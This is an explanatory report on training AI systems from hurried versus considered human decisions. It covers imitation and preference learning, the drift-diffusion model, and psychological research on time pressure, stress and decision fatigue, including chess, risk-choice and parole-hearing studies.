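# Training AI on Hurried versus Considered Human Decisions

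## What is the problem with learning from hurried people?

Many AI systems learn from records of human decisions. A chess program may train on moves from online games, a robot on recordings of people steering its arm, and a chatbot on the choices of paid workers who read two answers and pick the better one. People made many of these decisions in a hurry, and some while tired or stressed. Researchers disagree about what to do with such records. Some drop them, some use them unchanged, and others give them less weight or give the model the time the person had as an extra input.

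Chess illustrates the problem. Suppose a player has eight minutes for an online game. With five minutes left, the player studies a position and finds a sound move, but with five seconds left, the player moves almost without looking. The training set records each decision as a position paired with a move and counts both equally, though they are unlikely to be equally good. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured human play on Lichess, a free chess site that publishes its games. Players with more than half their time left lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) a move compared with the best move a chess engine could find, and thought for 4.5 seconds a move. Players with less than a twentieth of their time left lost 136 centipawns and thought for 1.2 seconds.

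In this report, a hurried decision is one for which the person had less time than they would have chosen to take. A considered judgment is one the person made with enough time, information and calm to stand by it. A quick decision is not hurried if the person had as much time as they wanted.

### Learning from actions and from choices

In imitation learning, a model trains on demonstrations, which are records of people doing a task, until it acts as those people did. The approach suits skills that are easier to show than to describe; *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The simplest version is behavioral cloning, in which the model predicts the person's action from the situation. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the loss for one example, meaning the penalty that training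 tries to reduce, as

ℓ = −ln π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is the action the person took, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to that action. If the model gave the player's move a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at a probability of 0.1 it rises to 2.30. Training lowers the average penalty over all the examples. Every example therefore has the same weight in the average, and no term in the formula refers to a clock.

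Suppose one position appears many times in the data, with half of the records from players with ample time and half from players in time trouble. The first group finds the right move in 90% of cases and the second in 60%. The model with the lowest average penalty then gives the right move a probability of 75%, which describes neither group. Dziwniel and Lu likewise argue that chess models without clock information learn a single averaged way of playing.

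In preference learning, a person instead compares two results and says which is better. People can often do this even when they could not produce either result themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

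Records of this kind are preference data. To get from choices to values, most systems use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each option a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A reward model learns to produce such scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual design for chatbots, which is a language model with a small extra component that outputs one number. Training adjusts this model until the answers people chose score above the answers they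 rejected. Its scores then guide the training of the model that the public will use. AI systems now supply part of this feedback, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Both methods rely on what a person did or chose to show what is good or wanted. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes this idea by treating human behavior as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set contains the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, it contains every way the person could have done the task. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βr), where r is the option's value to the person and β is how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, and as β grows without limit,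 the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

A reward model can misjudge preferences if it uses one value of β for everybody in all conditions. Suppose that a person values A above B by a gap of 2. At β = 1, this person picks A 88% of the time. If haste cuts β to 0.25, the figure drops to 62%, and a reward model that still assumes β = 1 will infer a gap of only 0.5, although only the person's attention has weakened. Haste may also push people toward particular mistakes, which is a worse problem because no value of β can represent them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by including in their formula a 10% chance that the person answers at random, but this chance stays the same however long the answer took.

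Anyone who relies on behavioral cloning to do a task well assumes that the moves it copies are good, although predicting those moves doesn't require that assumption. Santana states openly that the method presumes the expert acts optimally. For comparisons, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity.

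### Four reasons for a fast record

Response time is how long a person took to answer, not how long they had. A short response time can have several causes, with very different consequences for training.

A person may decide quickly because the choice is easy. A chess player who has just lost a piece often has one sensible reply, to capture back, and plays it at once. Similarly, *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that faster answers often indicate stronger preferences. This pattern fits the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it triggers a choice.

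A person who decides quickly may also be an expert. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a study in which seven annotators compared pairs of short stories. One of them worked unusually fast, but the researchers kept that annotator's answers because the person had a background as a professional reader and held a steady pace.

The person may have run out of time, like the player with five seconds left. Of the four cases, only this one makes a decision hurried in the sense defined above.

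Finally, the person may not have cared. *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (2026) describes an app for practising English grammar where learners answered many multiple-choice questions too quickly to have read them. The researchers excluded 5,662 answers that took less than 1.04 seconds. They suspected that the app's timer and leaderboard had encouraged the guessing, so pressure and indifference may be hard to separate even in principle.

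A fast answer may be among the best in a dataset if it comes from an expert or the question is easy, while a click from somebody who never read the question is close to worthless. A rule based on speed alone treats them alike. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of people's aesthetic ratings, used such a rule for quality control. The researchers did the rating tasks themselves to find a plausible minimum time, set it at 10 seconds for a still image and 30 for a video clip, and deleted the 3,254 faster answers, whatever the reason for their speed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which followed annotators' reading through their mouse movements, more cautiously suggests flagging answers after abnormally fast reading as potentially low in quality.

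Most datasets do not allow even that, because they do not include how long each decision took. The standard demonstration in Santana's account is a sequence of situations and actions. The database that Christiano and colleagues used for training held the two clips and the choice. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) looked for existing collections of slow human judgments and found that they did not explicitly record the time spent on each one. For example, a reviewer of an academic paper does not disclose whether the review took ten minutes or two hours.

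Online chess is unusually well documented. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) point out in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that the digital record holds the position, the move and the time the player took. From this and the rules of the game, a researcher can work out how much time was left and identify moves made in time trouble. But it takes other evidence to tell whether a quick move with plenty of time left came from skill, an easy position or boredom. In studying annotators, Kaufmann and colleagues compare each response time only with others from the same annotator, so that a naturally fast worker does not look like one with strong opinions. *XPASS-Vis* also looked for other signs of inattention, in annotators who gave nearly the same rating to everything or contradicted themselves when they saw an item twice.

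### Three aims

Even when we know why someone made a hurried decision, the right way to treat the record depends on what the model is for. Suppose a chess player with five seconds left moves the queen to a square where the opponent can capture it without losing a piece in return.

A builder may want a model that predicts what people do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, for example, ask "What move will a human play?" rather than "What move should be played?" For this purpose, the lost queen is a correct data point. A practice opponent that plays like a person sometimes blunders in time trouble, but does not blunder in the same way with five minutes left. The model's predictions go wrong only if it cannot distinguish the two situations.

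If the aim is to play well, losing the queen is an error, and a model that learns to copy it gets worse. But the quick recapture is a good example, and deleting all fast moves would remove it too. In chess, an engine can score each move regardless of how long the player thought. Many other tasks have no such check, so the conditions under which a person made a decision may be the best available clue to its quality.

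The third aim is to serve what people want, as a coach or an assistant would. For this aim, an assistant should use the move as evidence of the player's goals instead of copying it. If it assumed that the player meant to lose the queen, it would get those goals wrong. But the clock can also change what a player is trying to do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set aside the fastest games because players in them often care more about not losing on time than about the quality of their moves. In those games, a weak but instant move may be what the player wanted.

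When a model infers people's goals from their behavior, it matters a good deal whether it has the right account of how they go wrong. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew which kind of error a simulated person was prone to with one that assumed random noise. The wrong assumption made the inferred goals less accurate, and its effect was far larger than that of the differences between kinds of error. For example, one simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and so walked toward a small nearby reward. The learner that assumed noise concluded that the larger, more distant reward was not worth much.

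The same gap appears outside games. Evans and colleagues imagine a student who looks for video lectures on a site that ranks them by clicks and likes. Those signals mostly come from quick judgments, whereas the student would rather have the verdict of somebody who had checked the lecture against its sources. A model that predicts clicks perfectly could still serve this student badly. (Evans and colleagues sort judgments by how long they take. Dual-process theory, the better-known division of thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, sorts them by the mental process behind them.)

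### What a builder can do

The simplest option is to use the records as they are, so that every example counts equally. Filtering removes some examples from the training data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, for instance, discarded moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, to avoid near-random moves. Weighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a number, so that doubtful records affect the model less. Giving every example a weight of 1 is the same as using the records as they are, and giving an example a weight of 0 has the same effect as filtering it out.

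Conditioning keeps the examples and gives the model the circumstances in which each person acted, so it learns π(a | s, c), where c is something like the time left. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) does this for chess by giving the model the fraction of the clock that remains, though it first filters out the fastest types of game. The last option is to collect the judgments again under better conditions. Evans and colleagues gave people 15 seconds to answer an estimation question, then another 60 seconds to revise their answer, then another 180, which produced quick and slower judgments from the same person on the same question.

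## How do haste, stress and fatigue change what people decide?

Haste may add noise to people's decisions, making them less consistent, with extra mistakes that fall in no particular direction. It may also shift decisions systematically, for instance toward the safer of two bets. How a builder should handle records of hurried decisions depends partly on which effect haste has, because a model can average out noise if it has enough examples, but a shift stays in the data however many examples there are. Stress and fatigue could have either effect too. Psychologists have studied all three conditions for decades, but in many of their experiments noise and a shift look the same.

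### Fast and slow thinking

Much of this research starts from dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized under the names System 1 and System 2. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual description, in which System 1 is fast, automatic, effortless and emotional, and System 2 is slower, more controlled and effortful. If the theory is right, a deadline stops people before System 2 finishes, and hurried decisions should show the faults of System 1.

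Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defend a more careful version of this division. They define deliberate thinking as thinking that depends on working memory, the small mental store in which people hold and rearrange information. The other kind is usually faster, but they do not define it by speed. David Melnikoff and John Bargh reject the division altogether, because the features assigned to each system often do not occur together. Experienced drivers, for example, steer with little effort, which is a System 1 feature, but they also steer on purpose and can stop when they like, which are System 2 features. If Melnikoff and Bargh are right, we can infer little about how a person reached a decision from the fact that it was fast.

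Wim De Neys accepts the distinction between fast and slow thinking but doubts that only slow thinking produces correct answers to hard problems. The main evidence is the two-response experiment. In a typical problem, somebody picks one person at random from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 clowns. The person is funny, and participants must judge whether a lawyer or a clown is more likely. The stereotype suggests a clown, but the group's makeup is strong evidence for a lawyer.

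In the version that *Adieu Bias* describes, participants memorize a pattern of four dots in a grid of nine squares, then have three seconds to answer the problem. Next, they pick the pattern out of four candidates and answer the same problem again with no time limit. The deadline and the memory task are meant to minimize deliberation in the first answer.

*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that the vast majority of people who ended up with the correct answer had also given it the first time, which suggests that they usually didn't need deliberation to reach it. Experiments in which people answer only once support this, since time pressure and memory tasks make correct answers only slightly less common.

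Most first answers can still be wrong. Suppose that 40 people in 100 finish with the correct answer, that 34 of them had it at once, and that nobody abandons a correct answer. Rethinking then helped six people, and 60 were wrong both times. On a problem like this, paying annotators for the extra time would produce six more correct labels in every hundred.

It is also uncertain whether the first answers were free of deliberation. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, average compliance with the five-second limit was only 24% in one version of the experiment and 28% in another. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025) describes an attempt to leave less room for deliberation by enlarging the grid and cutting the deadline from 6 seconds to 5.5, but notes that no agreed threshold rules deliberation out. This uncertainty matters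 more to theorists than to someone collecting training data, who can use a correct hurried answer whichever process produced it.

### Deadlines and risk

Experimenters can rule out the other reasons for a fast answer by randomly choosing who has to hurry. Many of these experiments study choices about risk, and they show how hard it is to distinguish a shift in preferences from noise.

Kirchler and colleagues ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with an even chance of a larger amount or nothing. Some choices were about winning money and others about losing it. One group had to answer within 7 seconds, and another had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. Across the experiments, the hurried group gambled less when they stood to win (61% of choices, against 67%) and more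 when they stood to lose (53%, against 46%). They were also less consistent. As the guaranteed amount rose, between 17% and 29% of hurried participants switched back and forth between it and the gamble, compared with 3% to 15% of those who had to wait.

Random answering does not explain the result for losses, because it would have moved the share of gambles from 46% toward 50%, whereas the share rose to 53%. Kirchler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with separate terms for noise and attitude to risk, and both differed between the groups.

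However, this compares haste with an enforced delay, and people do not normally have to wait before answering. The last of the four experiments included a third group who could take as much or as little time as they liked. For losses, this group and the hurried group both gambled 45% of the time, while the group that had to wait gambled 40% of the time. So the waiting changed people's attitude to losses, and the deadline had no visible effect on it. For wins, the hurried group gambled slightly less than the free group (60% against 64%), but that difference could be due to chance. The deadline did make choices noisier than in the free group, clearly for wins and less certainly for losses.

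Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, showed 43 people the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, allowing 30 seconds per choice one time and two seconds the other. Participants took the riskier gamble 36% of the time with 30 seconds and 40% of the time with two. This increase could reflect more random answers rather than a greater willingness to take risks. Random answers split evenly between the two gambles, so if time pressure had simply made people answer at random in two out of seven choices, the rate would also have risen from 36% to 40%.

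To separate the two explanations, Olschewski and Rieskamp gave each gamble a value

U = EV + β × SD

where EV is the average payout, SD is how widely the payouts spread, and β is the person's attitude to risk, which is negative for somebody who dislikes it. The probability of choosing gamble y over gamble x is then

P(y) = Φ((U_y − U_x) / θ)

where Φ is a standard S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and θ measures noise. With a large θ, even a big difference in value leaves the choice close to a coin flip. If haste makes people bolder, β should rise, and if it makes them erratic, θ should. The estimate of θ went from 0.15 to 0.32 under time pressure, while β hardly moved.

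A second experiment, with 60 people and a time limit based on each person's speed during practice, gave the same result. It also included pairs in which one gamble was better regardless of a person's taste for risk, so choosing the other was an error. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, participants chose it 3% of the time without time pressure and 10% of the time with it.

Some people also switched to a shortcut, such as comparing only the worst outcomes of the two gambles. In the first experiment, the estimated share who used one rose from 4% to 23%. The second experiment's results were in the same direction but less conclusive. These shortcuts produce predictable errors rather than noise. But even when the model allowed for them, most of the change was still a loss of consistency.

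Other experiments disagree about whether haste makes people more or less cautious. *Tempus fugit* reports no effect on choices about wins and more caution about losses, the opposite of what Kirchler and colleagues found. *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* also found more caution about losses when people read descriptions of the odds, but no effect when they learned the odds from experience. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* agrees with Kirchler and colleagues on the direction of the effect but notes that the field has no consensus. There is much stronger evidence that haste makes risky choices noisier than that it makes people more or less cautious.

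### Framing and snap judgments

The evidence for a shift is stronger when something in the situation, such as the wording of a choice, tempts people toward a particular mistake. In *Time to Pay Attention?* (Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson, 2021), participants received some points, say 60, and could gamble them all or take a sure result worth the same on average. The screen described the sure result as "keep 15 points" half the time and "lose 45 points" the other half. The two descriptions mean the same, but people gamble more when they read about a loss, which is called the framing effect.

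Roberts and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and tested 40 students. The framing effect was larger with a one-second limit than with no limit. Random answers could not have produced the increase, because they would be equally common under both wordings and would shrink the difference between them.

A later eye-tracking study, *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), found the same pattern. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, however, reports a check in which a four-second limit did not change the framing effect. This is weak evidence against the other two studies, because the check had only 40 participants, split between the two conditions, and four seconds is a far milder limit than one second.

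Roberts and colleagues, who tracked participants' eyes, propose that haste changes decisions because people have to look at information before they can use it, and looking takes time. This is simpler than the usual explanation, that haste leaves decisions to an emotional System 1. Under the one-second limit, participants looked sooner at the cues that signalled a reward and often chose before they had looked at everything. An annotator who has to compare two long answers quickly may similarly read only the opening of each. The training set would then record a fair judgment of the two openings as a judgment of the full answers.

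Stereotypes are another source of predictable mistakes. In the weapon identification task, a face appears briefly on a screen, followed by either a gun or a harmless object, and the participant has to say which it was. Payne, Lambert and Jacoby (2002), in *Best laid plans*, found that people more often mistook harmless objects for weapons after a Black face, and weapons for harmless objects after a white face. Payne's review, *Weapon Bias*, adds that split-second decisions magnify the bias and that it occurs even in people who are trying to avoid it.

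When participants in a later experiment could reconsider their quick responses, they almost always corrected their errors, according to Ohio State University's *Whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns*. Payne concluded that they had seen the object correctly but had failed to control their response in time. Here the hurried answer clearly differs from the one the same person would stand by.

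A slightly looser deadline can hide the bias. In a related task, participants decide whether to "shoot" a figure who may or may not be armed. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* explains that with a limit of 850 milliseconds, race mainly affects how long people take to respond and has little effect on their errors. A dataset that recorded answers but not response times would look unbiased, although the bias could reappear in the errors under a tighter limit.

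The effects are sometimes small. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026) tested about 440 police officers and civilians on the shooting task, using Arab and white figures. Participants made fewer errors on armed Arab figures than on armed white ones and responded to them faster, with effect sizes of about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

### Are hurried people more generous?

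In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people playing a game gave more money to a common project when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. They played in groups of four strangers, and each player chose how much to contribute. Everybody gained if all contributed, but each player did better by keeping the money. The researchers suggested that cooperation is an intuitive habit that reflection can override. If so, records of hurried decisions would make people look kinder than they are on reflection.

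*Registered Replication Report* (2017) combines the results of 21 laboratories that repeated the key experiment using a plan registered in advance. Hurried players contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference. In the original data, the same calculation shows hurried players contributing 8.6 points more.

The replication also showed that the original finding likely arose because the 2012 analysis left out hurried players who missed the deadline. When the 21 laboratories left out such players, about 66% of their hurried group, a difference of 10.37 points appeared in their data too. Leaving them out undoes the random assignment, because people who manage to answer in time may differ from those who don't.

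A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Suppose half of all players are generous and give 80% of their money, the other half give 40%, and nobody changes their contribution under pressure. The true average is then 60% with or without time pressure. Suppose also that generous people are quicker, and that of 100 hurried players, 24 generous and 10 less generous ones beat the deadline. Those 34 give 68% on average, so anyone who analyzed only them would conclude that haste had raised contributions by eight points.

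The same thing can happen when a builder filters training data by response time. Removing slow or fast answers may also remove a certain kind of person from the data. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* confirms that people vary considerably in how well they cope with deadlines, and that those who cope differ from the rest in their choices and personal traits.

Across 82 experiments with 29,315 participants, the average effect of intuition on cooperation is about two percentage points. About half of that comes from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. In the others, which used deadlines, distracting tasks and similar methods, the average effect is about one point and may be zero.

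An average effect near zero could still include changes in opposite directions. In two preregistered studies with 304 adults, Teoh and Hutcherson (2022, *The Games We Play*) found that players under time pressure look for different information in different games, and that what they look at influences how generous they are. *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* (2025) reports that haste made generous people more generous relative to selfish ones, although the effect was tiny. If this finding is correct, records of hurried decisions would exaggerate the differences between people while getting the average about right.

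### Stress

Acute stress is a short-term reaction to a threat or demand. It often accompanies haste, but people can be stressed even when they have plenty of time, and experimenters can induce stress without imposing a deadline.

The best-known claim is that stress makes people fall back on habit. In a common test, the experimenter trains people to make one response for one reward and another response for a second, then makes one reward less attractive, for example by letting people eat as much of it as they want. People acting with a goal in mind should stop working for that reward, while people acting from habit should continue. In the original experiments, stressed participants kept working for it more than unstressed ones did.

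*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* reports two preregistered replications that followed the original procedures as closely as possible, with more participants. Neither found a difference between the stressed and unstressed groups. But even the unstressed participants kept working for a reward they no longer wanted. Their behavior was not goal-directed to begin with, so the experiments could not show whether stress would have made it less so. The replications therefore weaken the claim that stress favors habits, but don't refute it.

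In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) used a different test. They trained participants thoroughly to make certain responses, either to win money or to avoid losing it, and then set the trained habit against a new goal. Across two experiments with 129 people, acute stress did not make the habit stronger. Brain recordings provide some support for the original claim. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* found that in stressed people, brain activity carried less information about the outcome of an action and more about the action itself. It is unclear whether such a change is enough to alter decisions outside the laboratory.

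Stress may also affect risk taking. Kirchler and colleagues cite experiments in which stress made people more cautious about gains and more willing to take risks to avoid losses. In other experiments they cite, stress or a dose of the stress hormone cortisol made people more cautious about gains. They interpret these results as signs of System 1 thinking. But their data show how easily noise can be mistaken for a change in attitude, and studies of stress also have to rule that out.

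### Fatigue

*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision fatigue as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less mental effort. The theory therefore predicts that people will increasingly choose whatever is easy or usual as they tire.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) traces the idea of decision fatigue to Roy Baumeister's account of self-control as a limited resource that people use up. Early laboratory studies seemed to confirm this account, because people who had just done one task that required self-control did worse on the next, an effect called ego depletion. But two large multi-laboratory replications, led by Martin Hagger in 2016 and Kathleen Vohs in 2021, found effects close to zero.

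The most famous evidence from real decisions is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and recovered after a food break. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases was effectively random, so tired judges must have been defaulting to the easy answer of leaving the prisoner in jail.

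Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they were less likely to get parole at any time of day. Andreas Glöckner pointed out that judges may avoid starting a long case just before a break. Since favorable rulings take longer, the last cases of a session would then be mostly refusals even if no judge got tired. These objections make an effect of the reported size hard to believe, though they do not prove that fatigue had no effect.

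Studies of doctors have a similar weakness. The 2026 article on military physicians cites findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in their shifts and more opioids for back pain toward the end of the day. But afternoon patients may differ from morning patients. The theory is also loose enough to fit many results. Researchers have counted both more prescriptions and fewer recommendations for surgery as signs of fatigue.

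Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a test that avoids these problems. They used records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, in which 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed care. A journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for the caller's type of complaint, and would rate cases as more urgent, to be safe.

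The test relied on overlapping shifts. Between one and five in the afternoon, nurses from the morning shift, who had worked for six and a half hours on average, took calls alongside nurses who had worked for about half an hour. The phone system assigned callers from the same queue to both groups practically at random, so if fatigue changed decisions, the two groups' ratings should have differed.

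Tired nurses rated the urgency of calls almost the same as less tired nurses did. The odds of giving the usual rating were 7% higher for the tired group, with a margin of error from 6% lower to 20% higher. Their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher. A second comparison, of calls before and after a break, showed small differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

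In the same calls, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of callers around eight in the morning, 19% around six in the evening and 21% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to changes in who calls and which clinics are open, but a less careful analysis could have mistaken it for decision fatigue. Anyone who labels training data by time of day to mark tired decisions could make the same mistake.

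The result has limits. The main comparison between shifts used fewer than 10,000 of the calls, although that was enough to detect an effect half as large as one reported earlier for surgeons. The nurses also had software to guide their questions, which may have protected them from lapses, and nobody measured how tired they felt. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) includes some evidence for decision fatigue, from a study of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings. The forecasts became less accurate as analysts issued more of them in a day. Accuracy is a better measure than a change in prescriptions, because forecasts can be checked against actual earnings. But analysts chose when to issue their forecasts, and earnings may also be harder to predict on busy days.

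### Why the kind of error matters for training

Haste has the best-established systematic effects. Severe deadlines make people more influenced by wording and stereotypes, and randomized experiments support both findings. The effect depends on the task. Haste has almost no effect on cooperation. It clearly makes choices about risk noisier, but researchers have not settled whether it makes people take more risks or fewer. Stress has the next-best evidence, with some support from controlled experiments but failed replications of its best-known effect. The evidence is weakest for fatigue from hours of ordinary work, since the most careful field test found no effect and the laboratory effect behind the theory did not replicate. This ranking does not cover sleep deprivation.

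Noise affects a reward model differently from a shift. Suppose that people with time to think prefer answer A to answer B in 70% of cases. If hurried annotators click at random 30% of the time and otherwise judge as usual, A's share falls to 64%. A model trained on their choices still ranks A above B, but underestimates the gap. It also takes about twice as many comparisons to establish with the same confidence which answer people prefer. A developer who knows the noise level can correct for it, or can buy more labels.

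Now suppose B opens with a confident sentence and hurried annotators read no further, so A's share falls to 45%. The model learns that B is better, and a million more hurried comparisons would only reinforce that preference. Giving all of these labels a lower weight would help only if the dataset also contained considered judgments that could outweigh them.

In imitation learning, hurried people's mistakes do more harm when they are all the same mistake. If people take the right action 40% of the time and spread the rest evenly over ten different mistakes, the right action is still the most common, and a model that always picks its most probable action will choose it. If the mistakes all fall on one tempting action, the model will choose that action instead, because people take it 60% of the time. A model meant to predict hurried people should still learn both patterns.

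A builder can find out which kind of error a dataset contains by asking some of the annotators to judge the same items again without hurrying, as in the two-response experiment. Suppose they preferred the longer of two answers 65% of the time in a hurry and 50% of the time on reflection. Random clicking would have pulled their hurried choices toward 50%, so they must have been favoring length.

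## Is a fast answer a careless answer?

A short response time is not a reliable sign of carelessness. In the drift-diffusion model, the standard mathematical account of how long a choice takes, people answer quickly for two reasons, one of which makes their answers more accurate and the other less accurate.

### How the drift-diffusion model works

Suppose a person has to choose between two options, one of which is better. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, describe the decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. A steady drift moves the total toward the better option at speed v, while random noise pushes it up or down. After time t the total is

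W(t) = v·t + B(t)

where B(t) is the noise, which has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √t. The person stops as soon as the total reaches one of two thresholds. At +b they choose the better option, and at −b the worse one. A mistake happens when noise carries the total down to −b before the drift can carry it up to +b.

The drift v represents how much better one option is, or how easily the person can tell. The threshold b represents how much evidence the person demands before answering. Somebody in a hurry can save time by lowering b.

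Two formulas follow:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

The first comes from comparing each path the total could take with its mirror image. Because of the drift, a path that ends at +b is e^(2bv) times as likely as its mirror image, which ends at −b. With v = 1 and b = 1, the odds of ending at +b are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

In the second formula, tanh(bv) is the chance of a right choice minus the chance of a wrong one, here 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The total always finishes at +b or −b, so its average endpoint is b·tanh(bv). Dividing that by the speed v gives the mean time. The table compares four cases, in arbitrary units of time.

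| Case | v | b | Right choices | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Easier choice | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Hurried person | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Very easy choice | 4.3 | 1 | over 99.9% | 0.23 |

Making the choice easier speeds up the answer and raises accuracy. Lowering the threshold also speeds up the answer but reduces accuracy, an effect psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The hurried person and the person with a very easy choice take equally long on average, but the hurried person is wrong more than a quarter of the time, while the other is almost never wrong.

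If v and b stay fixed, response time carries no information about accuracy. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan show that the time a decision takes is then independent of which option the person picks. This follows from the mirror-image argument, because the odds e^(2bv) do not depend on how long the path took. If a person answers a thousand equally difficult questions with equal care, the quickest hundred answers should be right about as often as the slowest hundred.

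In this model, any link between speed and accuracy therefore comes from differences in difficulty or in care. Fast answers tend to be better than slow ones when a dataset mixes easy and hard questions, and worse when it mixes calm and hurried people. Most real datasets mix both, so response time alone cannot show that an answer was careless. Judging that also requires knowing something about how hard the question was, how fast the person usually works and whether there was a deadline.

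The first formula is also the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 2bv between the two scores. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the drift-diffusion model reduces to Bradley–Terry when one ignores response times. This connects the threshold b to β, which measures how rational a person is in Jeon and colleagues' formula. If v is the difference in value between the options, β equals 2b, so a person who demands half as much evidence has half the β. Some methods for training reward models use response times to distinguish a weak preference from a low threshold.

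Chess data support the predicted link between difficulty and speed. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) measured how long strong players on Lichess thought in blitz games, which last a few minutes. They thought longest when the best move was only about 10 centipawns better than the second-best, and generally moved faster as the gap grew.

### When players set their own pace

Professional chess can be used to test whether fast decisions are worse. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analyzed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games. The games were classical (at least two hours per player), rapid (10 to 60 minutes) or blitz (3 to 10 minutes). The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory. They counted a move as good if it was a chess engine's first choice,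 and compared moves by the same player within the same game.

Faster moves tended to be better. In classical chess games, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move. For scale, in an earlier version of the study, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), players thought for an average of 2.7 minutes per move and found the best move 56.5% of the time.

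Easy positions account for part of this result. When Sunde and colleagues adjusted for the time left, the amount of searching the engine needed and the gap between the two best moves, the figure fell from 2.3 points to 1.8. But in all three formats, the chance of finding the best move declined steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so the pattern was not limited to a few instant, obvious moves. The chance also declined with thinking time when the researchers excluded positions in which the opponent had just captured a piece or given check, so automatic recaptures cannot explain the pattern.

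Later papers sometimes misreport this finding. Kumar S, for example, cites the 2022 version as evidence that faster decisions lead to worse play, though it found the opposite.

The study also does not show that the players should have thought less, because they decided for themselves when to stop. A player who sees a strong move at once can check it briefly and play it, whereas a player who finds a flaw in every candidate keeps thinking and may still choose badly. Sunde and colleagues therefore suggest that a long think is a sign that the player found the position hard, in ways that the engine's measures of difficulty miss. The headline of LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university, includes the words "The faster the better", which readers could easily mistake for advice. The study did not make anybody move faster, so it does not show what effect that would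 have.

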